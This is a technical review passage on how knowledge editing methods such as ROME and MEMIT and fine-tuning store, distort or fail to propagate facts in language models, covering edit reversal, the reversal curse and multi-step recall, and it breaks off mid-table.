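Nishi and colleagues tested whether a language model behaves in the same way by editing Llama 3 8B Instruct, whose hidden states also arrange the months in a ring. The prompts asked which month comes eight, nine or ten months after a given one. They used MEMIT to make the answers one, two or three months too early, so that eight months after January became August, July or June instead of September. Each size of shift took 36 edits, one for each combination of 12 starting months and three intervals, which they made in batches of four.

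As the edits moved the answers further, the ring at layer 19 lost more of its shape and the model scored lower on a general reasoning benchmark. The decline was gradual, unlike the sudden drop in the small transformer. A similar test on Mamba, a language model that is not a transformer, gave similar results.

This is a harsher test than changing a single fact, because the edits covered every month and contradicted everything else the model had learned about the calendar. The results are therefore weak evidence about the effects of editing where one person lives.

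Nishi and colleagues note that their small model may not capture how larger models behave. They regard the link between edit distance, distortion and lost accuracy as strong evidence that shattering causes the loss, but do not claim to have proved it. A longer move requires a larger change to the weights, which alone could damage both the ring and the accuracy.

### Whether fine-tuning does as much damage

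All four methods in the ring experiments calculate their updates directly, so those experiments can't show whether gradient training distorts a map to the same degree. The comparisons that include fine-tuning measure only behaviour. Meng and colleagues compared ROME with fine-tuning a single layer on one CounterFact statement at a time. They tested fine-tuning both with and without a limit on how far each weight could move.

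| Model | Method | Edited fact | Reworded prompts | Neighbouring subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | None | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| GPT-2 XL | Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | Limited fine-tuning | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| GPT-J | None | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| GPT-J | Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 |
| GPT-J | Limited fine-tuning | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 |
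| GPT-J | ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |

Free fine-tuning spread the new answer to reworded prompts, but also to most of the neighbours. Limited fine-tuning spared the neighbours, but the new answer often failed to carry over to reworded prompts. In one test, the researchers taught GPT-2 XL that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine. After free fine-tuning, the model said that another physicist, Robert Millikan, studied the human mind. After the same edit with ROME, it still placed Millikan in astronomy.

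Fine-tuning can do more damage than an edit when changing a single fact, but the order can change over many facts. In the runs of 2,000 edits, fine-tuning hurt neighbouring subjects slightly more than ROME did but kept more of the new facts. When Meng and colleagues added 10,000 facts to GPT-J at once, fine-tuning with a penalty on large weights did far better than repeated ROME edits. The fine-tuned model got 69.6 percent of the new facts right and kept most of its accuracy on unrelated facts.

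These baselines are also harsher than most fine-tuning, since they change a few weights until the model repeats one sentence. The broader comparisons of base and fine-tuned models described earlier can't answer the question, because their measures could miss a local break like the one Nishi and colleagues found. A direct test would be to fine-tune their ring model on the same false facts and measure *R* at several learning rates, with varying numbers of true facts mixed in.

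### Whether the old fact survives

ROME completely erases the old value from the edited matrix. In the worked example, the first column of *W* was (1, 0), but the formula would have produced the same *W*′ if it had been (5, 7). In general, nobody can recover the value that *W* gave for **k**∗ from *W*′ alone. If the old fact returns, the information must therefore come from other weights, or from the small differences between the average key **k**∗ and the key in an actual prompt.

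The old answer often returns after an edit. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) describes edited models that give the new answer to a plain question but go back to the old one when the prompt contains certain additions. In one example, the model had learned a new US president, but adding "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" to the prompt brought back its original answer.

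Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, reversed edits by setting some of the edited weights to zero. They trained a single mask, a list of positions in the matrix to zero, on many edits at once. Zeroing 4.5 to 15.3 percent of one edited matrix made the old answer more likely than the new one for 68 to 82 percent of edits the mask had not been trained on. The mask contains no information about those facts, so the old answers must have come from the model.

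The study also suggests how the edit overrides the old fact. In GPT-2 XL, ROME made the edited layer's contribution to the answer about 35 times larger than normal. Attention heads in later layers then picked up this signal, while the later MLPs contributed much as before. When the researchers kept the mask in place during editing, ROME's success rate dropped from 98 to 38 percent. They conclude that these methods suppress old facts instead of overwriting them, which would also help explain why edits often fail to reach related facts.

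Changing only the input can have a similar effect. In *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026) trained a prefix of 16 vectors to go in front of any prompt to an edited model. They tested it on three models and five editing methods, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit. On facts not used to train the prefix, it restored the unedited model's top prediction 80 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent for a prefix of ordinary text.

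The prefix seems to work partly by changing the key. In models edited with MEMIT, it reduced the size of the edit's contribution by 64 to 87 percent. But the reduction was about as large for facts the prefix failed to recover, so something else must also affect whether a fact is recovered.

The 80 percent figure overstates how much knowledge came back, because the score counts any match with the unedited model's answer, even when that answer is wrong. Without a prefix, the unedited models stated the correct fact for only 22, 33 and 53 percent of prompts. Prefixes trained on edited models also raised the average accuracy of the unedited models from 36 to 55 percent, so the prefixes help models recall facts in general as well as counteract edits. Baser and colleagues warn that recovering an answer does not show that the old fact is intact in any particular place in the network.

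The mask and the prefix are both evidence that a direct edit usually adds a strong new link and leaves much of the old one in place. One possible reason is that the methods change only MLPs. *Balancing Knowledge Updates* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traced facts in Qwen2.5-7B and found that attention in roughly the first five layers also had a strong effect on the answer. The paper argues that attention stores facts too and that edits should also change it. However, the early attention layers also assemble the subject's name from its tokens, so their effect may not come from stored facts.

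The size of the new link also makes it easier to find and remove. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows how the rank-one form of ROME's change can help identify the edited layer. Because such an edit is concentrated in the matrix's strongest rank-one pieces, removing them can reverse it. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026) weakens the pieces by different amounts to try to reverse chosen edits while keeping others.

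Further fine-tuning can also remove edited facts. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) found that it removed them more easily than facts learned in pretraining, and that freezing the edited layer helped preserve them. The paper suggests that an edit is stored in one layer and learned from one wording, whereas pretraining presents a fact in many wordings and probably spreads it across many layers.

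## How new facts depend on relations learned in pretraining

Whether fine-tuning can teach a model to use a fact also depends on how many different wordings of it the model saw in pretraining. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, studied this with models trained from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, so they knew exactly which sentences each model had seen.

### Biographies that models could recite but not use

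Each biography gave a person's birth date, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and place of work in six sentences. The researchers pretrained the models on everyone's biography and fine-tuned them on questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?" They then asked the same kinds of question about the other half. Every answer was in the pretraining text, so fine-tuning only had to teach the models to retrieve it.

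With one biography per person, the models predicted the first token of each detail with over 99 percent accuracy when reading the biographies. After full fine-tuning on questions about half of the people, they answered nearly all of those questions correctly, but they averaged 9.7 percent on questions about the other half. Using larger models, making up to 1,350 passes through the biographies, and changing the low-rank fine-tuning settings did not solve this problem, but varying the pretraining text did.

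| Biographies of each person in pretraining | Accuracy on the other half |
|---|---|
| One, with the six sentences in a fixed order | 9.7 |
| One, with the sentences in a random order | 4.4 |
| Five wordings, fixed order | 41 |
| The same six sentences in five orders | 70 |
| Five wordings, each in a random order | 96.6 |

To explain the difference, Allen-Zhu and Li trained linear probes to predict each detail from the hidden states at several points in a biography. In the model that had seen one biography per person, the probe for the employer was right about 2 percent of the time until the token just before the employer's name, where it was almost always right. The model had tied the employer to all the text before it, roughly as "the person born on this date in this city, who studied this subject at that university, works here". A question supplies only the person's name, which isn't enough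 for the model to recall the employer. Birth dates, which always came straight after the person's name, were the one detail that models often got right, at 33 percent.

When the wording and order vary, only the name comes before the employer every time. In the model pretrained on five varied biographies per person, probes could read all six details with nearly 100 percent accuracy before the text had stated any of them. Across all versions of the pretraining data, the accuracy of probes reading the details from the name alone correlated closely with the model's accuracy after fine-tuning.

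A model can also answer questions about a fact better when its training text states other facts in varied ways. The researchers added five varied biographies for each of 100,000 more people, and fine-tuned on questions about these people only. Accuracy on the original people, who still had one biography each, rose from 4.4 to 86.8 percent. Adding ordinary text from Wikipedia and books did not help, so the extra text seems to need a form similar to the biographies. The varied biographies apparently trained the model to attach details to names, and it then did so for everyone.

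### Fine-tuning on facts and questions together

Another remedy was to mix the questions about half of the people into pretraining from the start. Accuracy on questions about the other half was 86.6 percent, even with only one biography per person. *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models* (Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) repeated this comparison entirely within fine-tuning, using pretrained models of about 3 to 4 billion parameters and 10,000 invented people. Fine-tuning on biographies and questions together beat fine-tuning on biographies first and then questions by more than 38 percentage points, although both methods stored the biographies.

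Zhang and colleagues compared the hidden state just before a Llama model retrieves a detail from a biography with the hidden state it computes for the matching question. For one of the six details, the two were similar enough for recall for 76 percent of people after mixed training, but only 20 percent after training in two stages. Pretraining had exposed these models to text about millions of real people in varied wording, but that did not prevent poor recall of new facts that fine-tuning taught in a fixed form.

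A small adjustment at the end of a network may not fix a badly stored fact. *Facts in Stats* (2025) trained small transformers on facts that appeared in few sentence templates, then retrained only the output layer on varied data. The models still failed to use the facts in new templates.

### When fine-tuning on some facts unlocks the rest

*Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* turns these findings into a theorem. Suppose there are *R* ways to phrase a relation, such as "was born in", "comes from" and "hails from". In pretraining, each common fact appears in *K* of them, chosen at random. Fine-tuning then uses *n* questions about common facts, in a question format that pretraining never used. With enough questions, the share of the remaining facts that the model gets wrong is at most

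*R* · exp(−*nK*² / 2*R*²).

Pretraining stores each fact under the phrasings in which it appeared, and fine-tuning has to connect the new question format to those phrasings. Fine-tuning on a question about one person connects the format to the *K* phrasings that pretraining used for that person. The model can then answer questions in that format about anyone whose facts it stored under the same phrasings, so the fine-tuning data needs to cover every phrasing but not every person.

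With 50 phrasings, 5 of them per fact, and 1,000 questions, the bound is 50 × exp(−5), or about 34 percent. Doubling the questions to 2,000 lowers it to 0.2 percent. Doubling *K* has the same effect as quadrupling the number of questions, which fits the large gains from varied biographies. But with 2,000 questions and 100 phrasings, the bound exceeds 100 percent and guarantees nothing. When *nK*/*R* falls below a certain constant, the theorem shows that a fixed share of the answers may stay wrong even though the facts are still in the weights.

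The result also covers rare facts that pretraining stated in only one way, provided the fine-tuning questions are about common facts. This matches what happened when Allen-Zhu and Li added well-documented people. Low-rank fine-tuning needs many more questions, because the required number grows with the square of *R*. The proof assumes a single layer, a single relation, and token vectors at right angles. A test on Llama-3.2-1B supports the prediction about common facts, but the effect was modest. Fine-tuning on the capitals of frequently viewed places gave 26 percent exact answers, while fine-tuning on those of rarely viewed places gave 21 percent.

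*Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026) studied small transformers that learned facts about many subjects in pretraining but could not infer from examples in a prompt which kind of fact to supply next. After fine-tuning on some of the subjects, the models could do this for all of them. Compact encodings of the kind of fact formed in their hidden states at the same time, so fine-tuning here seems to have organised the stored facts in a new way as well as helping the models retrieve them.

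Fine-tuning brings out much less existing knowledge when each answer is arbitrary. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) fine-tuned a model to give the code numbers of terms from a standard catalogue of gene functions. The model then gave the correct code for 5.8 percent of the 379 terms that it had previously got wrong and that were not in the fine-tuning set. Most of these were terms whose code the base model had occasionally produced when its answers were sampled with a lot of randomness.

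### How a new fact reaches its consequences

In the studies above, the models had to repeat a stored fact in a new format. In the John Doe experiment, Feng and colleagues studied how a model draws a conclusion from a new fact, such as inferring the language spoken in John Doe's city from the fact that he lives in Tokyo. They sort the model's components into three groups. Informative components store the new fact in their changed weights. Upstream components process the question to give the informative components the right input, in this case the name. Downstream components turn the informative components' output, Tokyo, into the answer, Japanese.

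The researchers found the informative components by giving the base model one component's fine-tuned weights at a time. The other two groups needed different interventions:

- To find downstream components, they kept a component's old weights but gave it the input it receives in the fine-tuned model. A component that helps to answer only when this input already contains the new fact is downstream.
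- To find upstream components, they replaced a component's output with its average over many prompts. They measured the damage with the later layers' old weights and again with their new ones. An upstream component matters more when the later layers have learned the fact.

Running every intervention separately would be slow, so they estimated the effects from gradients.

The experiments used 20 invented people and 20 cities. One dataset contained facts about where people live. The other contained facts about who a city's mayor is, such as "The mayor of Tokyo is John Doe", and the test asked for the mayor of the city that contains a certain landmark, such as the Senso-ji temple. The new fact is the first step of the reasoning in the residence dataset and the second step in the mayor dataset.

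The early-middle MLPs at the person's name stored the new residence facts, and late MLPs and attention heads at the last token were downstream of them. For the mayors, the late layers at the last token stored the new fact, and the early-middle MLPs at the landmark's name were upstream. So the early-middle layers handled the first step and the late layers the second, regardless of which step was new.

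A sentence such as "John Doe lives in Tokyo" doesn't show which step of answering a later question will use that fact. To test whether it matters which layers store a fact, Feng and colleagues froze some of OLMo-7b's 32 layers during fine-tuning. The table shows the average rank of the right answer among 20 options, where 0 is best and guessing gives about 9.5.

| Frozen layers | Language spoken in a person's city | Mayor of a landmark's city |
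|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| First 24 | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| Last 8 | 0.1 | 6.6 |
| All | 9.3 | 9.5 |

The model learned the facts themselves perfectly, with a rank of 0, except when every layer was frozen. Two models can therefore answer the direct question equally well but differ greatly in what they can conclude from the fact. If a developer trained only the last eight layers on Elin Berg's move, the model would probably say that she lives in Japan but might get her currency wrong.

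Ordinary fine-tuning changes both the first 24 layers and the last eight, though not equally. When the researchers trained all the layers and then restored the first 24 to their old weights, the average rank of the residence facts themselves worsened from 0 to 5.1. Restoring the last eight instead did not worsen it.

### The order of facts and consequences

The model must have learned the downstream route from Tokyo to Japanese in earlier training. Feng and colleagues propose that a model learns such routes when it is trained on a consequence of a fact it has already stored. Suppose a model has stored the city where someone lives, and a later document mentions the language spoken there. Gradient descent can lower the error by memorising the new sentence or by learning to extract the language from the stored fact. If the consequence comes first, there is no stored fact from which to extract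 the language.

Researchers used made-up verbs to test whether the order of training affects what a model can infer from new facts. They paired each city with an arbitrary animal, so that "John Doe dax Tokyo" implied "John Doe wug the tiger". They took pretrained models and trained them further on the "dax" facts and their "wug" consequences for 80 people, in different orders, then fine-tuned them on only the "dax" facts for 20 new people. All the models had learned the training sentences. Those that had seen the facts first, or facts and consequences mixed together, inferred the new people's animals much better than those that had seen the consequences first. The last group still did a little better than guessing, and the researchers don't know why.

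They also recorded how the weights of a model that already knew the facts changed as it learned the consequences, then added this change to a second model that had learned a reshuffled list of people and cities. The average rank of the correct animals for the reshuffled list improved from 9.1 to 1.1. As a control, they instead added the change from a model trained only on the consequences, and the average rank was 8.4. The first change had evidently captured a general step from city to animal. It also contained some memorised answers, because the correct animals for the original list had an average rank of 3.3.

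Fine-tuning clearly added something here that could be used in learning later facts, since nothing in the base model linked Tokyo with tigers. But the effect was fragile. At a learning rate about three times higher, OLMo-7b learned the residence facts just as well but was much worse at inferring their consequences. Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2 showed the same pattern, but it was weaker and depended more on the training settings.

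Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, tested whether models learn to infer one fact from another only when the link between them makes sense. They fine-tuned five models on one fact about each invented person and gave a second fact, paired with the first, for only a fifth of them. The models then had to supply the second fact for everyone else, from ten candidate answers, five of which were of the right type. A model that had learned only the type, such as "a colour", would give the correct answer an average rank of 2, counting from 0.

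| First fact and second fact | Best model's rank | Worst model's rank |
|---|---|---|
| City and its real language | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| City and a wrong language | 0.19 | 4.55 |
| Country and programming language | 0.15 | 3.63 |
| Profession and colour | 0.82 | 1.84 |
| Sport and music | 0.17 | 1.28 |

Some models learned arbitrary pairings well from about four people per pair, while others did hardly better than guessing an answer of the right type. Every model did best on the real languages, which pretraining had already linked to the cities. Huang and colleagues trace the invented links to a bias in gradient descent towards weight matrices with a small total strength. A single rank-one piece that maps a name to both Paris and French has a smaller total strength than two separate pieces. Training that ties a new name to Paris therefore tends to tie it to French too, whether or not the pairing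 is true.

### When Europe becomes crab

Mehri and Schütze built new relations on old ones. They took a relation that a base model had already learned, such as the continent of each place, and replaced each answer with a random word, so that Europe became crab and Asia became zebra. The fine-tuning sentences described a novel in which each place has an animal emblem, such as the crab for Italy, and never mentioned continents. The researchers then asked the model, in a new wording, for the emblems of places that were not in the fine-tuning data.

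They compared three measures for each relation:

- Recall is how accurately the base model picks the old answer, as in completing "Paris is located in".
- Linear readability is how accurately a linear probe on the base model finds the old answer, minus the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer.
- Generalisation is how accurately the fine-tuned model gives the new answer for subjects it did not train on.

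All the models learned every fine-tuning subject perfectly, so the relations differed only in how well that learning generalised. Within each of the eleven models, which ranged from 2 to 27 billion parameters, generalisation across the 70 relations had a correlation of 0.87 to 0.92 with readability and 0.63 to 0.74 with recall.

A relation might do well for simpler reasons, such as having few possible answers, so Mehri and Schütze controlled for recall, the number of answers, the number of fine-tuning subjects, and how often the subjects appear in a large open collection of pretraining text. With all four held constant, the correlation for readability was still 0.70 to 0.82. When they held readability constant instead, the correlation for recall fell to 0.40 to 0.58, so recall adds some information, but less than readability does. In their smallest model, replacing the animals with 13 other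 kinds of word gave correlations of 0.91 to 0.93.

The wrong answers also matched the probe's top answers more often than expected by chance. A fine-tuned model that answers "zebra" for Munich has in effect placed Munich in Asia. Across all models, the probe's top three answers for a subject accounted for 21.5 percent of such errors, compared with 8.8 percent when the researchers shuffled the wrong answers among subjects. The base model's top three answers accounted for 11.5 percent, compared with 7.3 percent after shuffling.

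### Relabelled relations and new ones

The simplest reading of these results is that the new relation is the old one with different labels. The probe's task supports this reading, since sorting places into "Europe" and "Asia" is the same problem as sorting them into "crab" and "zebra". The study therefore compares two ways of learning one classification from the same subjects, training a linear probe on frozen hidden states and fine-tuning every weight in the model. Fine-tuning could have rearranged the places and succeeded where the probe failed, but the two methods mostly did well and badly on the same relations. Fine-tuning seems to have attached new words to groups that the base model already separated.

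However, fine-tuning may not have reused the components that answer "Paris is located in". Features for climate or language could sort many places by continent just as well. The weaker correlation with recall suggests that the grouping matters more than the ability to state the old answer. The evidence is also correlational, since Mehri and Schütze did not test the effect of changing a relation's readability. Allen-Zhu and Li came closer to such a test by changing the pretraining text, which raised both probe accuracy and fine-tuning success, though only for artificial biographies.

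For a relation to count as learned from nothing, a probe on the base model should fail to predict its answers, and the fine-tuned model should still get cases outside the training data right. The new data must therefore contain a pattern of its own. Assigning a random animal to each place would meet only the first condition, because nothing would determine the answer for a place outside the training set.

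The made-up city animals partly qualify. Fine-tuning created the link between each city and its animal, and new people's animals followed from that link. But the link was a list of 20 pairs, and the model already knew all the cities. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) may be a more general example. It continued training GPT-2 small on text generated from an artificial network of relations, then tested inverse relations (if A is B's parent, B is A's child) and symmetric ones (if A is B's spouse, B is A's).

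| Training samples | Inverse relations | Symmetric relations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| 10,000 | 20.2 | 23.4 |
| 30,000 | 37.5 | 38.3 |
| 50,000 | 98.9 | 99.3 |

*Percentage of correct completions.*

The sudden rise resembles the one in models trained from scratch on the same kind of text, so it doesn't depend on pretraining. But GPT-2 had presumably read about many parents, children and spouses, and accuracy alone can't show whether it learned these rules afresh or connected the new text to rules it already knew.

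New items can also join a structure the network has already learned. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained a small transformer on seven geometric tasks about 5,075 real cities, such as finding the distance between two cities. The model never saw coordinates, but its hidden states formed a recognisable world map. Park then fine-tuned it on 100 invented cities in the Atlantic, using examples from one task at a time, mixed with the original data.

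After fine-tuning on angles between cities, the model could use the new cities in the other tasks too, but after fine-tuning on distances it could use them only for distances. Park also tested pairs of tasks, and fine-tuning on distances plus another task often gave worse results than fine-tuning on the other task alone. When the fine-tuning data included distances, a probe trained on real cities made errors nearly ten times larger in locating the new ones. A model that had the invented cities in its pretraining data placed them as accurately as any others, so their position in mid-ocean was not the cause. Park suggests that gradients from the distance task change the hidden states along directions that the other tasks don't use, but does not identify the mechanism.

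## Why fine-tuned facts often fail in multi-step questions

Fine-tuning can teach a model to state a fact correctly without enabling it to use that fact in a multi-step question. For example, a model fine-tuned on the fact that Elin Berg moved to Japan may answer "Japan" when asked where she lives, but give the wrong answer when asked for the currency of the country she lives in, even though it already associated Japan with the yen. The currency question takes two steps, and it doesn't mention Japan, the bridge entity that connects them. A model can also fail when a question reverses the direction of the fact it learned. After learning "Elin Berg is the architect of the Harbour Library", it may be unable to answer "Who is the architect of the Harbour Library?"

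### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named the second failure in *The Reversal Curse*. They invented facts about celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and rewrote each one in 30 ways. One set of facts always put the name first, and another always put the description first. A third set gave its facts in both orders, in separate documents, so that the models could learn that such facts are reversible. They fine-tuned GPT-3 models on all three sets and tested the models on the first two.

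| Order in fine-tuning | Questions in the same order | Questions in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Description, then name | 96.7 | 0.1 |

*Percentage of exact answers from the largest GPT-3 model.*

The reverse link seems to be absent, not just weak, because the models gave the right name no higher probability than a random name from the same data. Other training settings and a dataset more than ten times larger did not help. Yet models can easily reverse a fact that is in the prompt.

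The failure is milder with real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time, but when asked for the child of one of those parents, it named the celebrity only 33 percent of the time, even with ten attempts per question. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in its training data, and GPT-4 may have learned to withhold information about private individuals. But the Llama-1 base models, which had no such training, were also much better at naming parents than children.

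### Why the reverse link is missing

The associative memory described earlier gives the simplest explanation. Learning "A is B" raises the score for B after A, but if the two vectors are at right angles, the score for A after B stays at zero. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (Jeon, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier proof of the same asymmetry in a one-layer transformer, where training drives the probability of B after A towards one but never raises the probability of A after B above chance.

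In the simplest geometric memory, the score for linking A and B is φ(A) · φ(B), which is the same in both directions. The reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" often fails to infer "B is A", is therefore some evidence that fine-tuning stored these facts as one-way entries. It isn't conclusive, because a real network may represent an item differently as an input than as an output.

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, think this difference is a main cause of the failure to reverse facts. A transformer assembles the name of a person it reads in its lower layers, but forms the name of a person it is about to mention in its upper layers. If the two representations don't match, the network can't link them to the same person. When the researchers replaced names with a single learned vector per entity, ordinary transformers learned to reverse facts.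 The mean reciprocal rank of the right answer, which is 1 when it always comes first, was between 0.81 and 0.98. A network that used names but predicted the next entity's representation instead of its words could also reverse facts, though it did worse as more entities shared a first or last name.

A model can learn how "father" and "son" are related but be able to use the relation in only one direction. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* found this in models trained from scratch on text about invented families. For some people, the text stated only that A is the father of B. The question "Who is the son of A?" requires the inverse relation but keeps A before B, and the best models answered over 95 percent of such questions correctly. Accuracy dropped substantially on questions that put B first.

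### Training that makes facts reversible

The most direct remedy is to train on both directions. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trained models on each text forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, which greatly improved performance on reversal tasks. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) instead changed the training objective and raised Llama's score on one reversal task by about 70 percentage points.

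In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) examined what such objectives change inside a model. They trained models to restore hidden words in a sentence, which sometimes required supplying A given B. On the invented celebrities, this raised reversal accuracy from about zero to 45 percent in Gemma-3 4B and to 86 percent in BERT-Large, an older model that reads text in both directions. When they hid only words other than A, accuracy was zero on every dataset where they could run this test.

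Even the successful models did not seem to store a fact once and use it in both directions. Their hidden states for a fact and its reverse were far apart. In the models that predict text from left to right, a linear probe could not tell whether a step led from a fact to its reverse or to an unrelated fact. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that training probably added a second entry for the reverse direction, although a linear probe would miss a more complicated connection.

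Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, got models to reverse facts without training on any reversed ones. They added sentences that map each name to itself and so contain no new information. Their proof for a one-layer transformer relies on a bias towards weight matrices with a small total strength, which Huang and colleagues also used to explain invented links between facts.

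A simplified example shows the idea. Take a matrix with one column each for Alice and Bob in the question, and one row each for Alice and Bob as the answer. Learning that Alice's husband is Bob puts a 1 in Alice's column and Bob's row. The matrix with the smallest total strength then has zeros everywhere else, including in Bob's column and Alice's row, which the reverse question needs. Sentences that map Alice to Alice and Bob to Bob add two more 1s:

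[[1, *x*], [1, 1]].

The total strength is about 2.24 if *x* is 0 and falls to 2 if *x* is 1, because a matrix of four equal entries is a single rank-one piece. The bias therefore favours filling in the reverse link.

In a real model, the wording of these sentences mattered. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on 100 randomly paired couples. After training on the facts alone, the model never answered a reversed question correctly, and adding "The name of Alice is Alice" did not help. Accuracy reached about 50 percent when they added "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and repeated the original facts six times. It was nearly 100 percent when the names were single-token numbers and about 10 percent when the names were three tokens long. One obstacle is that the model quickly learns to copy the final name in the question, so it answers that Bob's wife is Bob.

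Masked diffusion models, which fill in blanks using the text on both sides, are less prone to the curse. Jeon and colleagues explain this in a one-layer model. When the model fills a blank, the token B raises the score of A by

α × *Y*(A, B),

where *Y*(A, B) is a stored association and α is how much attention the blank pays to B. Training on "[blank] is B" increases *Y*(A, B). The reverse question, "B is [blank]", uses the same *Y*(A, B), and only α differs. Under some assumptions about the attention vectors, the attention scores in the two orders are positively correlated, so the reverse question can usually reach the stored association. But reading in both directions doesn't remove the problem. According to *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), an edit to such a model can still fail to take effect when the question comes from the other side, so its editing method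 writes the fact from both sides.

### Two-step questions from the prompt and from memory

Two-step questions are hard even for facts from pretraining. In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) measured how much easier they are when the facts are in the prompt. They linked facts from Wikidata into chains of up to six steps. For example, "In what year was the director of Jaws born?" takes two steps. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. In the memory test, the researchers used a chain only if the model could answer each of its single-step questions. In the prompt test, they gave every entity an invented name so that memory could not help, and they mixed in 16 other chains.

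DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models answered all two-step questions correctly when the facts were in the prompt, but only 37 to 64 percent from memory. On four-step questions, Kimi still answered 81 percent correctly from the prompt, while no model exceeded 12 percent from memory. On six-step questions, accuracy from the prompt also fell, to between 4 and 29 percent.

Multi-step questions are easier when the facts are in the prompt, because the bridge entity appears there as a word that every layer can attend to. When the facts are in the weights, the model has to produce a representation of the bridge entity early enough for later layers to look up the next fact. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites evidence that later layers often fail to use the bridge entity even when the model has retrieved it correctly.

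Facts supplied in the prompt help less when they contradict the model's weights. In *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) identified facts that models got wrong and supplied the correct ones alongside multi-step questions on general knowledge, code and mathematics. The gains were small, and some models did worse than with no added facts. Performance also fell as the number of corrections grew. *ImplicitHop* avoided such conflicts by using invented names.

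### Where the second step reads the bridge

*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) attributes the failure of fine-tuned facts to the form in which fine-tuning stores them. Its main test uses 213 questions from MQuAKE, a standard benchmark for edited facts. In each question, fine-tuning changes the answer to the first step, and the second step asks for a fact about that new answer that the base model should already know. For example, fine-tuning teaches the model that the figure skater Yulia Lipnitskaya is a citizen of Latvia, and the question asks for the official language of her country. The fine-tuned model answered "Latvia" instead of "Latvian".

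Shi trained a separate rank-8 LoRA update for each new fact in Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, using a sentence that stated the fact and six rewordings of it. The models then recalled the new facts 97 to 100 percent of the time, and the base models could answer 86 to 91 percent of the second steps on their own. Yet all three models answered only 30 percent of the two-step questions. They would have answered more than 80 percent if the steps worked as well together as they do separately. The base models answered 51 to 54 percent of the original versions of these questions using their own facts.

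To find out at which layers the second step needs the bridge, Shi wrote second-step questions that replaced the country's name with a phrase such as "the country of citizenship of" a person. At the phrase's last token, Shi replaced the hidden state at one layer with the base model's hidden state for the country's name in a neutral sentence, "This is about Latvia". In Qwen2.5-7B, this worked at layers 2 to 10. Across the three models, it raised accuracy from 3–6 percent to 20–26 percent, compared with 22–34 percent when the question named the country. Replacing the state at late layers did not work.

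Shi also tested where the second step stops reading the bridge by blocking attention to it from a given layer onwards. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, at least 90 percent of the right answers survived when the block began at layer 24. The second step therefore starts reading the bridge in the early-to-middle layers and has finished by layer 24.

Fine-tuning barely changes the bridge's hidden state in this window. At layer 24 of Qwen2.5-7B, the relative squared distance between that state and the new entity's was 0.70 before fine-tuning and 0.79 after. The share of questions in which the state was closer to the new entity than to the old one rose from 23 to 38 percent. So the model could output "Latvia" while most of its second steps still started from the old country. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* found similar late recall for invented films.

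On a fill-in-the-blank version of the 213 questions, Shi repaired most of the damage by replacing only the fine-tuned model's hidden state for the bridge with the base model's state for the new entity. Across the training methods tested, this raised accuracy in Qwen2.5-7B from 21–28 percent to 54–55 percent. Accuracy after patching was 35–45 percent in Llama-3-8B and 45–51 percent in Qwen3-8B. Patching in the state for the old entity or an unrelated one gave at most 20 percent. The later layers could evidently still carry out the second step when they received the right input.

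### Training the bridge directly

Shi's remedy adds two terms to the usual training loss:

*L* = *L*(text) + *w* (*L*(read) + *L*(keep)).

*L*(text) is the ordinary next-token loss on the new fact and its rewordings, and *w* is a weight, set to 3. The first added term is

*L*(read) = ‖*h* − *e*‖² / ‖*e*‖².

Here *h* is the hidden state of the model being trained, taken at the end of a phrase that describes the bridge, such as "Elin Berg's country of residence". The target *e* is the base model's hidden state at "Japan" in "This is about Japan", at the same layer. Shi uses the layer where the second step finishes reading the bridge, which is layer 24 in Qwen2.5-7B. If *e* were (3, 4) and *h* were (3, 0), the loss would be 16/25, or 0.64. Training lowers the loss by moving *h* towards *e*, so that the description produces nearly the same state as the country's name.

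The second term, *L*(keep), penalises how far the same kind of phrase has moved from the base model for three other people. Without it, changing Elin Berg's country to Japan could pull other people's countries towards Japan too. The model generates the descriptive phrases itself, and training uses no two-step questions.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
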